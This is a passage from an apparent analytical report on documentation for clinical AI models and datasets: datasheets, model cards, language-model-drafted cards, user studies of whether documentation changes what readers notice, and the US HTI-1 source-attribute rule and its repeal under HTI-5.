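Labelling is therefore among the least documented items for the European products, though some items are documented even less often. The public documents for only one of the 14 products discussed the harm that a wrong output could cause, and none included a plan to monitor for bias. The documents for four products explained how the developers had divided the data between training and testing, which a reviewer needs to know to rule out leakage.

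Researchers seldom count empty labelling fields, so it is hard to say how common they are elsewhere. Lin and colleagues did not record whether a summary named the reference standard. None of the 11 categories in *AI Transparency Atlas* covers labels, and neither do the usual model card sections that Liang and colleagues searched for. A document can therefore score well in most of these studies without any information about who decided the right answers.

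### Empty fields and false ones

A reviewer who sees a blank field knows what to ask the vendor, but a false answer is not visible in the same way. Most completeness studies give a false answer the same credit as a true one. Fehr and colleagues state that their scores do not reflect whether the information is correct. Neither do the Epic, FDA and Hugging Face figures, because the researchers who produced them did not compare the documents with the data behind them.

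As a result, very little is known about accuracy. The best evidence comes from single cases that somebody checked, such as the reversed chest-pain codes in the Heart Disease dataset and the unreliable emphysema labels in ChestX-ray14. These cases show that serious errors occur in well-known datasets and can last for years, but they can't be used to estimate how common such errors are, because researchers tend to check a dataset when they already suspect a problem.

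*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research on models in general that found a significant gap between developers' performance claims and results in independent use. Such a gap does not prove that the claims were false, because the developer and the independent users may have measured different things. Epic and the Michigan team, for example, tested the first sepsis model against different definitions of sepsis.

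To measure the documents' accuracy properly, researchers would have to draw a random sample, choose some checkable statements from each document and compare them with the underlying records. They could count patients, look for patients who appear in both the training and the test data, and have experts recheck some labels. Vendors rarely give outsiders the access this requires. Hospitals could more easily check the documents for datasets they own.

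### Scoring datasets

One proposed remedy is to replace long questionnaires with a short one that yields a score. Chicco and colleagues consider the datasheet too demanding for most makers of biomedical data, and they think users struggle to find the important facts in it. Their ten-question Venus score draws on the datasheet, Kaggle's usability score and the data requirements in the European Union's AI Act. They kept topics such as the data collection device and protected attributes like genetic ancestry, but dropped Kaggle's points for a cover image.

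A set of weights turns the answers into a score. Chicco and colleagues tried the score on twelve datasets of six kinds and consider the results promising enough to recommend it. Such a trial can show that people are able to answer the questions. Testing whether a high score means trustworthy data would require checking whether high-scoring datasets contain fewer errors.

A total score also does not show which questions were answered well. Good answers about a dataset's licence and purpose could partly offset a poor one about its patients, although licence details do not prevent misdiagnosis. A reviewer should therefore ask for the ten answers as well as the total.

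Older scores examine the data instead of its description. The European Thoracic Aggregate Data Quality score, for records of lung operations, includes nine checks for contradictions. One flags patients recorded as dead at discharge but alive thirty days later. A toolkit from IBM measures technical properties such as duplicates and label purity.

Chicco and colleagues object that these technical scores are a poor guide to whether a dataset deserves trust. A program cannot detect from the records alone that a study excluded people who did not speak English. But automated checks can catch false data, which a questionnaire cannot, although they would have missed the wrongly named codes in the Heart Disease dataset. It is best to use the two approaches together.

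### Machine-readable records

Another proposal is to store the answers in a format that programs can read, such as an AI bill of materials. This is a structured list of what went into a model, including its datasets, its licence and any model it builds on. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an existing program to generate these lists for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, selected from nearly three million because they had more than 100 downloads.

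Every list contained the fields that the format requires, which do little more than identify the model. Limitations, safety risks, environmental impact and meaningful descriptions were often thin or missing. Erfan and colleagues chose not to fill gaps by hand, so the lists contained only what developers had already published. The format makes the gaps easy to count across thousands of models, but someone still has to provide the missing information.

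A program can supply some of the documentation if it runs during development. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that creates a signed record of the datasets used and their checksums while a model is training. The developer cannot forget to list a dataset or change the list later without being noticed. The tool would not capture whether a radiologist or a keyword search had produced a dataset's labels, so a person would have to record that.

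Li and colleagues successfully used a language model to read FDA summaries. Programs can now extract facts from ordinary text fairly well, which weakens one argument for special formats. An error rate of 10% to 20% may be acceptable for measuring trends across a thousand devices, but it would be too high for a hospital deciding whether to buy one of them.

### Cards drafted by language models

Language models can also write the documents. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on 2,541 models and datasets, mostly from general AI research. The language models had to write each model card or data card from a research paper alone.

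The researchers measured completeness as the share of a reference card's completed fields that the language model also filled in. To measure faithfulness, they had three other language models rate how well the text matched its source, on a scale from 1 to 5, for a sample of 500 cards.

| Measure | Model cards, lowest to highest | Data cards, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 13% to 79% | 28% to 70% |
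| Faithfulness (out of 5) | 3.38 to 4.50 | 3.18 to 4.33 |

Even the best performer, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, left out 21% of the model card fields and 30% of the data card fields. All ten models wrote less faithful data cards than model cards. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the papers, which tend to treat datasets as secondary and contain little about privacy or maintenance. Completeness was less consistent, as the four proprietary models filled in a larger share of the fields on data cards than on model cards.

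On average, the ten models filled in over 70% of the fields on explicit subjects such as performance, but under half of those on ethics and maintenance. When the researchers also gave a language model the code repository and the Hugging Face page, its results hardly changed.

One weakness of these figures is that language models also wrote the reference cards. Three small models produced drafts, and larger ones merged and corrected them using the paper, the code and the Hugging Face page. Two human annotators gave a sample of 100 finished reference cards an average of about 4.1 out of 5. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had also selected the evidence for the reference cards, which may have given it an advantage in the test. However, GPT-OSS-20B edited some of the cards and still scored near the bottom.

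Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) measured errors more directly in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*. They had a language model write cards for 48 models on Hugging Face from each model's paper, configuration files and other material, then checked whether the information was correct. Twenty-six cards (54%) had no errors. The other 22 typically had one inaccurate section each, usually because the text was speculative or the cited source did not support it.

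The test was fairly easy. Toma and colleagues chose popular models whose developers had already written cards of at least 1,000 words, so there was plenty of material to draw on. The research paper mattered most to the quality of the result. A language model would have much less to work with if a hospital dataset had no paper and only a few scattered notes.

Newer language models will probably make fewer errors and omissions, but they cannot report facts that nobody wrote down. For clinical data, these are likely to include how radiologists settled their disagreements or why one hospital did not record ethnicity. If a language model fills an empty field with a wrong guess, the field looks complete and the completeness score rises.

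Zhang and colleagues advise treating generated cards as drafts for people to check. A dataset's makers could have a language model fill in the counts, dates and scanner models from existing records and link each one to its source. The people who labelled the data would answer the questions about labels, and "unknown" would still be an acceptable answer. This would probably save some of the two months that a Healthsheet can take, though nobody has measured how much.

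## Studies of whether the documents change what readers notice

Even a complete and accurate document helps only if it changes what somebody notices or decides. The most direct test of this is in Boyd's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*. Boyd gave 23 people who work with machine learning an unfamiliar dataset and a questionable task. Eleven of them also received a datasheet.

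### Engineers with and without a datasheet

In the task, an imaginary chain of jewellery shops wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat offenders and predict suspicious behaviour. Boyd planted several ethical problems, such as invading shoppers' privacy and treating people as criminals before they had done anything. Boyd also picked 171 photographs of faces from a public collection so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who looked white, which could make the software less accurate for women and for people who didn't look white.

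Boyd wrote the datasheet from the collection's real documentation and added some invented details. It stated that the photographs reflected the users of the website they came from, who were mostly white and male, and that the people pictured had not necessarily agreed to this use. It did not mention the problems in the shops' plan.

Boyd randomly assigned participants to the two groups. Participants spent about 25 minutes exploring the material and planning their next steps while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with neutral questions about the plan and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues. The table shows when participants first raised an ethical issue.

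| First mention | With a datasheet (11 people) | Without a datasheet (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| While working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Boyd concludes that engineers with datasheets noticed ethical issues more often and earlier, meaning during the task rather than in the interview. Boyd did not compare how many minutes each group took to notice them, because it was often hard to tell when a participant had begun to see a problem.

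While working, 64% of participants with the datasheet spoke up, compared with 33% of those without it. Boyd reports no significance test. With so few people, the difference of about 30 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to 59, so the datasheet may have helped a great deal or not at all.

The material participants were reading when they spoke is better evidence that the datasheet itself made a difference. Four of the seven raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. Two were reading about consent and confidentiality, and the other two became worried about bias while reading how the photographs got into the dataset. Including later issues, the datasheet prompted six issues, half of them from passages on technical matters. That is encouraging for clinical documents, where most fields are technical.

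The two groups differed less on the flaw in the data. Five people with the datasheet and four without it mentioned biased training data while they worked. Anyone who scrolled through the pictures could see that most of the faces were white and male. A table of laboratory results has no such visible clue about its patients, so a datasheet might help more with clinical data, but this experiment can't show that.

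Participants in the datasheet group who thought an issue through mostly did so with the datasheet on their screens. One dismissed much of it as irrelevant until reading the answer that nobody had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs, and then said "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". Another took the datasheet's existence as a sign that somebody had already raised some of the concerns, but still read it critically and spent longer on the ethical problems than anyone else. A more hurried reader might have felt reassured and stopped reading.

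Participants voiced too few unprompted decisions for Boyd to compare those with and without the datasheet. Four participants considered replacing the dataset, and all four had the datasheet. A split that lopsided would be unusual by chance (p = 0.04, Fisher's exact test), but Boyd recorded many proposals, and at least one was likely to show such a pattern. One participant without a datasheet considered a more drastic response, stopping the whole project.

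Most participants wanted to change the mix of faces, but they disagreed about the right mix. Some wanted it to match the shops' customers, some wanted it to match the US population, and some wanted equal numbers from each group. One participant without the datasheet looked for a way to darken the skin in existing photographs automatically. Another, who had the datasheet, considered the same idea but rejected it because facial features also differ between groups.

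No participant took part as a clinician or an auditor. They had 3.5 years' experience on average, and eight were students. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so race and policing were probably on the minds of both groups. Boyd wrote the datasheet, ran the sessions and classified the remarks, using screen recordings that showed who had the datasheet. Boyd acknowledges that participants without the datasheet may have noticed the same problems but thought them irrelevant to the task.

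Ten of the 11 people who received the datasheet read at least part of it without being encouraged to. Three of them initially exclaimed at its length and closed it, but returned to it when they had questions about the data.

All but one of the 23 participants could name an ethical issue by the end of the interview. A direct question might therefore achieve much of what a datasheet does, with far less work. Boyd suggests that organisations ask such questions at irregular intervals, because people may answer "no" out of habit if the questions become routine.

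### What writers notice

Gebru and colleagues hoped that filling in a datasheet would make a dataset's creators think. Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence on this in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*. They asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to answer the datasheet's questions about a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed them before and after.

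The practitioners thought documentation would help people find datasets, introduce new colleagues to them and preserve knowledge when somebody left. One found the questions thought-provoking. But the practitioners did not connect the questions with possible harms until the interviewers prompted them, in some cases more than once. When asked whether the dataset was unsuitable for any tasks, five gave some version of "no". Another objected to speculating about effects on people, arguing that anyone could misuse any data.

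Many of the answers were also too short to help an outside reader. One practitioner, asked whether and how older versions of the data would remain available, wrote only "Yes". Others used terms that only their own team would understand. A hospital reviewer would learn little from a "no" to the question about unsuitable tasks, since the writer might never have thought about it.

Heger and colleagues stress that they were not evaluating datasheets. They sent every question at once in a 15-page form, without the usual guidance on when to answer each one. Ten of the practitioners also chose datasets that grow continuously, although the datasheet was designed for fixed ones. Even so, a hospital that emailed the same form to its data team could expect similar answers.

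In the interviews, one practitioner whose team kept a wiki page about its data said that most people glance at the page and then arrange a meeting to ask questions.

### Cards that people prefer or download

A document's layout may affect whether people take in its contents. *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) presents an interactive card for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. Readers can test the model on their own sentences, upload data and see results for particular groups. The card displays a warning when a group is small.

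Ten experts commented on an early design of the new model card. Twenty analysts who used such models at work but had no formal training in machine learning then saw a working version. Eighteen found it easier to read and understand than an ordinary model card, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work, though a few thought it contained too much. The analysts always saw the ordinary card first and then watched a demonstration of the new one, so practice and politeness may both have favoured the new card. They did not have to choose a model or find a fault in one, so the results concern only their preferences.

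In the expert interviews, one expert thought the model performed well for a certain group, then changed their mind after noticing how few examples the result was based on. A hospital reviewer should react the same way to a sensitivity of 80% based on ten patients. For this reason, the experts wanted cards to display group sizes prominently.

Liang and colleagues measured behaviour instead of opinions. One of them, an employee of Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had either no card or one of 100 words or fewer. The new cards averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team added them in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022. It then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards it left alone. The estimated effect is a difference in differences:

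effect = (change for models with new cards) − (change for comparison models)

The subtraction removes any trend that affects all the models equally, such as a seasonal dip.

In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison models, so the cards had no apparent effect. But in the second batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change.

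Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and could have affected the comparison models too. The researchers also do not say that they randomly chose which models would get new cards. The 29% rise may be real, but the study needs to be repeated with more models.

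Downloads are a doubtful measure of a card's value because a clear warning should deter people for whom the model is unsuitable, and this test would count that as a failure. *Learning From the Best* has a similar limitation. It links popularity to card features that help people understand, try out and cite a model, and its measures do not distinguish a card that is merely long from one that explains the model's limits.

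### Doctors and patients

The closest experiment with clinicians is *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 420 American doctors in family and internal medicine. The doctors were shown an imaginary patient and an imaginary AI tool called MedAssist. The survey randomly varied the decision (prescribing an antidepressant or referring the patient for an ADHD assessment), the tool's recommendation, and whether the doctor received more or less information about the tool.

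Extra information had no significant effect on doctors' confidence or their opinion of the tool's effectiveness, though Kim and colleagues had expected it to increase both. In further analyses, it also made no difference to whether the doctors would prescribe or refer, or whether they would choose to use the tool in their own practice. Doctors who already knew something about AI gave the tool more credit for improving their care than other doctors did, but the extra information did not affect them any differently. The researchers think overburdened doctors may not respond to additional information straight away.

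This result suggests that a longer label may not influence doctors at the bedside. It is less informative about audits, because the researchers did not score whether doctors had found a fault in the tool. The doctors spent only 10 to 15 minutes on the whole survey, and only about 4% of the original sample of 10,000 responded. They answered between May 2023 and January 2024, before generative AI became common in American hospitals.

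Patients seem to respond more. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues found in an earlier study that a slightly more detailed description of an AI tool made patients more comfortable with it. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026), they tested which details matter by showing 340 American patients mock labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. The labels varied in eight respects, and each patient chose between a pair of them 16 times.

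Information about regulatory approval, high accuracy, checks by the patient's own clinician, or an improvement over usual care made patients 14% to 19% more likely to trust the app, and also more likely to accept it. These four kinds of information did not include whether the developer had tested the app on outside patients or only internally, although an auditor would want to know this early on. The findings fit those of Yoo and colleagues, whose 18 heart patients also asked about regulators and their own clinicians. They call these "extrinsic trust cues", meaning reasons for trust that lie outside the technology.

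A label can therefore change what patients say they would choose, though not always for good reasons. Regulatory approval may reassure them more than it should, since it does not always rest on new clinical evidence. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a similar study about the diagnosis of a rash, cautions that preferences in an online survey might not match what people do.

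Searches found no comparable experiment on the people who audit or buy clinical AI, and none whose outcome was an audit finding, a rejected purchase or a changed model. The search topics were experiments on model cards, dataset documentation and clinicians. Two searches covered work since January 2025 on the preprint server arXiv, and two covered work since June 2024 in the medical archive PubMed Central. Such a study may still exist, because the searches did not separately target hospital committees, regulators or journal referees, and did not cover news or the general web.

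### Why "useful" is weak evidence

Much of the favourable evidence consists of opinions. The best example from health data is the survey by Heinke and colleagues, in which 37 of 45 ratings were favourable. The raters saw a blank template and judged how useful the answers would be if they came with a dataset. They did not read a completed document or use one for a task. Each template received seven to 11 ratings, and Heinke and colleagues describe the findings as exploratory.

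The survey also suggests that people can approve of a template without noticing everything it covers. When asked what the datasheet lacked, participants mentioned sampling, ethical review and consent, although it already has questions on all three. Some participants may have wanted more detail than those questions request, but others had probably overlooked them.

Usefulness ratings also don't measure whether a document is accurate. The researchers misled by the reversed chest-pain codes would probably have rated the Heart Disease dataset's documentation as useful, because it answered their question.

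Trust is an even worse measure, because more trust is not always better. According to *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, clinicians who trust AI are more likely to accept its recommendations, but clinicians often cannot tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, and their decisions become substantially worse when the AI is wrong. A model card that made them trust a bad model more would therefore do harm, yet it would count as a success in a study that measured trust. In *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025), Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues argue more broadly against judging clinical AI by trust, reliance and acceptance, because these measures miss important ways the technology fails to benefit patients. They call for studies in realistic clinical settings.

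Evidence from hospitals doesn't show whether the documents change what readers notice. Hospitals have answered survey questions about testing their models, but their answers don't show whether anyone consulted a document. The US government said it found no evidence that the documents were used, but this doesn't establish how they affect people who do read them.

### A trial that would measure the effect on audits

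A better trial could ask reviewers to find planted flaws in audit files for five fictional clinical models. Four of the files would contain ten flaws between them, taken from real cases, such as patients who appear in both the training and the test data, a disease group whose scans all came from one scanner, or medical spending used as a label for medical need. The fifth would have no planted flaws, to show how often reviewers raise false alarms. Boyd's use of jewellery shops is a precedent for planting flaws, although Boyd did not score participants against a list of flaws.

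The reviewers would be people who do this work, such as members of hospital committees, regulatory staff and journal referees. The researchers would randomly assign the reviewers within each profession to one of three groups.

| Group | Contents of each file |
|---|---|
| Usual material | Sales brochure, technical report and data dictionary, with the important facts scattered among them |
| Questions only | The same, plus a blank datasheet and model card |
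| Completed documents | The same, plus a completed datasheet and model card |

All three groups could also run cases through the model and look at a sample of the data. The first group needs access to the same facts as the third, because otherwise the trial would show only that people don't notice facts they were never given. The second group is there because Boyd's participants named so many problems when asked. If the second group did as well as the third, a short list of questions would be enough, and teams would not need to spend two months on a Healthsheet.

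The completed documents should be as imperfect as real ones. They could state some flaws and leave others for the reader to work out by combining two answers, such as the number of patients from each scanner and the number with the disease. On the remaining flaws, they would contain either no information or a false answer that the sample of data contradicts. Reviewers who believe a false answer may stop looking for the flaw, so the documents could make them less likely to find it. The researchers should report results separately for each kind of flaw, because an overall average could hide this harm.

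The main outcome would be the share of planted flaws that reviewers find. Two assessors, blinded to each reviewer's group, would judge this against a list fixed in advance. The researchers would also record false alarms, the time taken, and whether the reviewer would buy the model, reject it or ask for more tests. Time matters because a document that let a committee find the same flaws in half the time would be useful.

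The trial would need far more people than Boyd's. For a comparison of two groups, the usual formula for the number of results needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected shares of successes in the two groups. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the conventional 5% significance level. With Boyd's shares of 33% and 64%, and one result per person, n is about 39, more than three times the size of Boyd's groups. To detect a smaller improvement, from 40% of flaws found to 55%, a study would need about 170 results in each group.

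Each reviewer would supply ten results, one for each flaw, but these would not be independent, because careful reviewers tend to find more flaws than careless ones. To allow for this, the researchers would multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of flaws per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between results from the same reviewer. If ρ were 0.2, the multiplier would be 2.8, and each group would need about 476 results, or 48 reviewers, for a total of 144 reviewers. This value of ρ is a guess, but a small pilot study could estimate it.

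Reviewers who know they are in a trial may search harder than a committee at the end of a long meeting, so a second trial could follow real purchases. Hospitals might hesitate to withhold a document that a vendor had already supplied, but they could vary when the committee receives it. For half of the products, chosen at random, the committee would receive the document at the start of the review. For the rest, it would receive the document only after recording a provisional decision, which it could then change. Researchers would compare these provisional decisions with those made with the document, and count the extra tests, contract conditions and rejected products in each group.

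## Legal requirements for documentation, and the United States reversal of 2026

Since January 2025, a federal rule has required the makers of most American hospital record systems to supply documentation for the predictive tools in those systems. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026. Nobody has run a trial that could show whether the documentation helps.

The rule is known as HTI-1, short for *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. It comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that certifies electronic record software. Certification is voluntary, but ONC (2025) notes in its proposal to undo part of HTI-1 that hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in some programmes of Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people. The California Department of Justice cites an earlier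 ONC report that nearly all nonfederal acute care hospitals and about three-quarters of office-based physicians use certified products, so a condition of certification affects almost every hospital.

### What HTI-1 required

Since 2012, certified software had been required to show where its clinical advice came from. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a professional society for health technology, lists four items from the older requirement: a citation, the developer, the funding source and the date of release or revision. These items suit a drug-interaction warning, because a doctor can look up the cited research, but they reveal much less about a model that learned from patient records.

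ONC published HTI-1 on 9 January 2024. According to ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023), a new standard for decision support replaced the old one on 1 January 2025. The new standard added requirements for predictive tools, meaning software that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. This definition covers a sepsis model but not a fixed allergy warning written by a pharmacist.

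ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that a company supplying certified software had to provide the information for any predictive tool it supplied as part of that product, even if somebody else had developed the tool. Epic therefore had to provide it for its sepsis model. If a hospital bought a sepsis model directly from a start-up and connected it without the record vendor's help, the start-up generally did not have to provide the information.

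The regulation calls each required item a source attribute. The table groups the 31 attributes by subject, following the text of the regulation. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), a guide for software developers, reproduces that text.

| Subject | Attributes | What the company had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer; funder; what the output means; type of output |
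| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users; role in the decision |
| Uses to avoid | 2 | Unsuitable tasks, settings or patients; known risks and limits |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Inclusion and exclusion criteria for the training data; demographic and social variables among the inputs; demographic mix of the training data; its relevance to the intended setting |
| Fairness in development | 2 | Approach to making the output fair; steps to reduce bias |
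| External validation | 4 | Source of the outside data; who ran the test; demographic mix; method |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness in test data from the original source; the same in outside data; studies of effects on patients |
| Monitoring | 4 | How the developer monitors validity and fairness; results for each in local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the model; how often it corrects problems |

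Three of the 31 attributes describe who was included in the training data, the demographic mix, and how well the data match the intended setting. A fourth covers which variables the model uses as inputs, such as race, sex or social circumstances.

The list covers far less than a datasheet. It doesn't specifically require the number of patients, the collection period or the method of splitting the data, and it has no attribute for how the developer defined or assigned the labels. A company could complete all 31 attributes for a sepsis model without revealing that its labels came from billing codes, as they did for the first version of Epic's model. For some attributes, including those on external validation, a company could also state that the information was unavailable, so a hospital would at least know what was missing.

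According to HIMSS's fact sheet, users had to be able to reach a plain-language description by "direct display, drill down, or link out". A company could therefore put the attributes behind a link instead of on the screen where a doctor reads the risk score. Selected users could edit the attributes, for example to add results from their own hospital. The company did not have to make the attributes public.

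HTI-1 also required companies to analyse and reduce the risks of the predictive tools they supplied, and to publish a summary of how they did so. They had to keep both the attributes and their risk-management practices up to date.

### The repeal

On 29 December 2025, just under a year after these requirements took effect, ONC proposed removing them. The proposal, HTI-5, covered much more than AI. According to ONC's fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, it would remove 34 of the agency's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One of the revisions would "fully remove" what ONC called the AI model card requirements.

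ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the rule removes 14 criteria and revises seven. ONC thus dropped 20 of its proposed removals but went ahead with this one.

The press report *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists the parts of the decision support criterion that the rule removes: the source attributes, the risk-management duty and the duty to keep both up to date. Pennic says companies had to display the attributes "to clinicians at the point of care". This makes the old duty sound more intrusive than it was, because a link was enough.

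The final rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a procedural review by GAO, Congress's auditor. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* assigned the decision support change to the general effective date, and Nonalgorithmic's blog post on the final rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), also gives 28 December for the removal.

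As of 6 December 2026, companies still have to supply the attributes. A hospital that wants to keep the attributes of a product it already uses would be wise to save a copy this month. Companies may continue to provide them voluntarily, and hospitals can require them in their contracts.

### The government's reasons

ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), opens by presenting the whole package as a way to cut the burden on software companies, increase competition and encourage innovation. The proposal gives more specific reasons for removing the attributes. The account below takes those reasons from the California Department of Justice's February 2026 comment letter, which quotes and answers them, so it relies on an opponent's selection from the text.

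ONC gave four reasons:

- Most clinical users lack the time or technical background to use the attributes, and no public evidence shows that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one.
- No published research shows that the requirement improved how health care organisations evaluate or use AI, so the savings and benefits that ONC had predicted have not appeared.
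- Companies with certified products have to comply, while technology companies that sell similar tools without certification do not.
- Removing the burden will encourage innovation.

Nonalgorithmic reports that the final rule gives similar reasons: clinicians rarely opened the documents during care, and the cost of compliance discouraged investment. The blog also reports that ONC considers algorithm safety a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule, and that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal.

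The evidence on clinicians partly supports ONC. In the survey experiment by Kim and colleagues, extra information about an AI tool made no significant difference to doctors' confidence in it. ONC was also judging the rule against its own earlier hopes. *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), which ONC published shortly before the requirement took effect, urged clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers, "show me the source attributes!"

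But according to Nonalgorithmic, some commenters replied that the main readers were hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams, never clinicians on a ward. Such a team might read a sepsis model's attributes once, before approving it for use on 100,000 hospital visits. The attributes could determine whether the hospital used the model at all, even though almost no clinician would open them during those visits. A count of how often people open the attributes during care would not measure this effect.

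The cost argument is hard to assess because the published savings cover the whole rule, including the 14 criteria that ONC removed and the other six that it revised. They don't show how much the source attributes cost. Pennic gives the savings as $108.1 million a year from 2027, discounted at 7% in perpetuity. That is worth about $1.54 billion ($108.1 million / 0.07), close to the $1.55 billion in the headline.

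The complaint about uneven coverage is fair, because most hospitals that use generative AI use tools from companies other than their record vendor, and many of those tools may have been outside the rule. But it could equally justify extending the requirement to more companies, though ONC probably could not have done that alone because its programme covers only companies that seek certification. The California Department of Justice argues that ONC should not lower its standard to match the least regulated companies, especially when certified products are so widespread.

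### Does no evidence of use mean no use?

ONC's statement about evidence could be true even if many hospitals used the attributes. How much the lack of evidence shows depends on how likely their use was to leave a public trace.

Let p be the probability, judged in advance, that hospital committees made real use of the attributes. Let d be the probability that such use would have produced public evidence by now. Assume also that no such evidence would appear if nobody used them. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that committees used the attributes is:

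p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 50%. If d is 90%, meaning that use would almost certainly have become public, the search lowers the probability to 9%. If d is only 10%, the search lowers it only to 47%. ONC's argument therefore depends on d.

The value of d is probably low. HTI-1 did not require anyone to report how often users opened the attributes. Software companies and hospitals may have logs, but they have little reason to publish them, and the minutes of purchasing committees are usually private. The national hospital surveys did not ask about the attributes. Researchers would also have had less than a year to collect, analyse and publish data before ONC made its proposal, and less than two years before the final rule.

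Duke's Institute for Health Innovation redesigned its one-page label to match the 31 attributes, which is some public evidence of interest from a health system. The redesign does not show that a committee there ever used the attributes to make a decision.

The evidence from opponents is also weak on this point. In its letter, the California Department of Justice says that providers told its investigators that clear information from vendors is important, and that many hospitals had little insight into how vendors built their tools. But the inquiry began more than two years before the requirement took effect, and the letter does not say when the hospitals answered. Answers from before 2025 would show a need for the attributes, while later answers would suggest that the attributes had not solved the problem.

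The department also cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The respondents were members of an organisation that promotes model cards, and people can consider information important without reading it. The department adds that 36 health systems had adopted the coalition's own card, which is closer to evidence of use but concerns a different document.

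ONC's second claim, that no research shows the rule improved evaluation of AI, is consistent with the lack of experiments on hospital purchases, but that lack leaves the rule's effect unknown rather than showing it is zero. The government's strongest argument is therefore that a rule that costs companies money should have demonstrable benefits. But ONC was well placed to look for such benefits. It could have asked a few large vendors how often people in different jobs opened the attributes, and a sample of hospital committees what they had read before their last purchase.

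The California Department of Justice argues that if providers found the attributes hard to use, ONC should have revised them. Adding the source of the labels and the number of patients, for example, would have made the list much more useful to an auditor.

### Which duties remain

The table shows the main documentation duties and their status on 6 December 2026.

| Document or duty | Status | Who sees the information |
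|---|---|---|
| Source attributes | Required until 28 December 2026 | Users of the certified software |
| Summary of risk management under HTI-1 | Required until 28 December 2026 | The public |
| Evidence submitted to the FDA | Required for devices that need its authorisation | The FDA |
| FDA summary of a device | In use now | The public |
| Model card in a device's labelling | Recommended in FDA draft guidance of January 2025 | Users, and the public if the company or FDA publishes it |
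| US nondiscrimination rule | In force; prescribes no document | The hospital, and federal investigators if they ask |
| Technical documentation under the EU AI Act | Applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Authorities and the bodies that assess devices |
| Instructions for use under the EU AI Act | Applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Hospitals and other users |

### FDA guidance

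In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit about AI-enabled devices. It recommends describing where the training and test data came from, whether they represent the intended patients, and how the manufacturer kept the two sets independent. The manufacturer should also report performance by subgroup and explain how it established the reference standard, including the role of any clinicians who labelled the data. The guidance covers data labelling in much more detail than the 31 source attributes do.

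The FDA's draft guidance suggests a model card as one way to give users the main facts, and includes an example in an appendix. The card covers the device's intended use, the data behind the model, its performance and its limits. FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, even in final form, so a company can present the information another way.

The full submission is confidential. Outsiders get a public summary, which often leaves out basic facts about the data, and users get the device's labelling. A regulator may therefore know who annotated the test images when the hospital buying the product does not.

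FDA review also cannot fully replace HTI-1, because federal law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Nonalgorithmic notes that many tools inside record systems fall outside FDA review. For those tools, the nondiscrimination rule is the main remaining federal safeguard.

### The nondiscrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A regulation implementing it requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their patient care decision support tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs. They must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. Both duties have applied since May 2025.

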